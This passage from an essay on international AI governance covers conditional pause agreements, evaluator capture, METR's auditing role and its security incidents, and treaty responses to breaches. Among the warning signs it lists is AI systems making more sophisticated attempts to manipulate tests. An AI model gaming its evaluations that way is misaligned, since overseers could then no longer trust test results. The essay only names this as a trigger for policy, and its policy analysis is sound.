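Standards bodies are good at technical detail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has helped rival countries agree on security requirements for encryption equipment without revealing their own designs. Standards can also become binding indirectly, because WTO rules require members to base their product regulations on international standards where these exist. But members of standards bodies can use the process to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse an exception, but give the example of Chinese companies and officials who promoted standards in a UN telecommunications agency and then applied them to foreign companies in China.

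The government institutes have more expertise in testing frontier models. Members of their network have run a joint pilot test with software built by Britain and Singapore. China is not a member, so the network cannot settle a dispute with it. The Asia Society notes that no Chinese agency has clear authority to judge frontier AI, so China would have to decide which one to send before it could join.

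The UN includes nearly every country, and its scientific panel could give governments a common account of the evidence. But the UN cannot make the United States or China accept a limit, because only the Security Council can impose binding measures on a country that refuses them, and both countries have a veto there.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes restricting large training runs and dangerous research while letting people keep using today's AI. Governments would track chips and check how developers use them. The authors admit the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Governments that consider the danger small would also have to give up a lot immediately.

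An agreement that takes effect only under certain conditions would be less demanding. Wagman proposes that governments agree now on warning signs and slow particular kinds of development only when those signs appear. Her examples of warning signs include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and sudden jumps in computing power use.

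Disagreement about the danger can make it easier for governments to agree to pause if warning signs appear. Suppose each of two countries would lose 20 units by pausing. One government thinks the warning signs have only a 2% chance of appearing, so it expects to lose 0.4 units by signing. The other puts the chance at 40% and thinks a pause would then save it from a loss of 50 units, so it expects to gain 0.4 × (50 − 20) = 12 units. The more worried government could easily offer a concession that made the deal worthwhile for both, without either changing its view of the danger.

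The difficulty would come once the signs appeared, because the sceptical country would then face the full cost of 20 and might deny that they had appeared. The best triggers are therefore ones that a rival can see for itself. A jump in computing power may be visible from outside, but the share of research that AI does probably isn't, unless inspectors are already in the laboratory.

Amodei has suggested starting with easier agreements. As Huamani and Chan describe his proposal, governments would first ban plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They would then agree to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, and finally to set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. At each step, they would have to give up more potential advantage and inspect each other's work more closely. The first step would settle little by itself, but it would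 give the two governments some practice in handling accusations before the stakes became very high.

### When institutions make disputes worse

AI companies may gain too much influence over the organisations that are supposed to check them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, who might hesitate to publish a harsh report if they hoped to be invited back. Thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and says Goodfire refused. The refusal is a good sign, but an evaluator that might sell itself to an AI company has a reason to please that company.

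If a government suspects that evaluators are captured, a clean report from them may not stop it from attacking a rival's AI project. Suppose the government puts the chance of disaster from the project at 20%, just above the level at which it would attack. It then receives a clean report from evaluators who never raise false alarms and would report a serious danger 60% of the time if one existed. Its estimate should fall to 9% (0.08/0.88), and it would leave the project alone. If it thought the evaluators were captured and would report a serious danger only 10% of the time, the same report would lower its estimate only to 18% (0.18/0.98), and it would still attack.

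The public may also expect more of evaluators than they can deliver. METR had to explain in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work with AI companies consisted of informal pilots, not formal oversight. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a third researcher spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'. They disclosed this, but a politician who wanted to declare the problem solved could easily leave it out. Such false assurance is more likely to cause an accident than a war, because it encourages people to relax precautions.

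Leaks are more dangerous between states. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-like access to several companies would be a much more attractive target, because a spy who got into its files could learn about all of them. A foreign government could use such information to copy a model or plan sabotage. A company can reduce this danger by having evaluators work on its own computers, as Anthropic does with METR, but that lets the company see what they are looking at.

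An honest and secure inspection can also end badly if nobody has agreed on how to respond to a breach. The IAEA found Iran in breach of its obligations one day before Israel attacked. If inspectors discovered a forbidden training run, the other side would have a similar reason to act, and perhaps only weeks to do so. A treaty that set out milder responses first, such as a second inspection or a temporary shutdown of the data centre, would give the accused government a chance to explain or correct the breach before anyone considered force.
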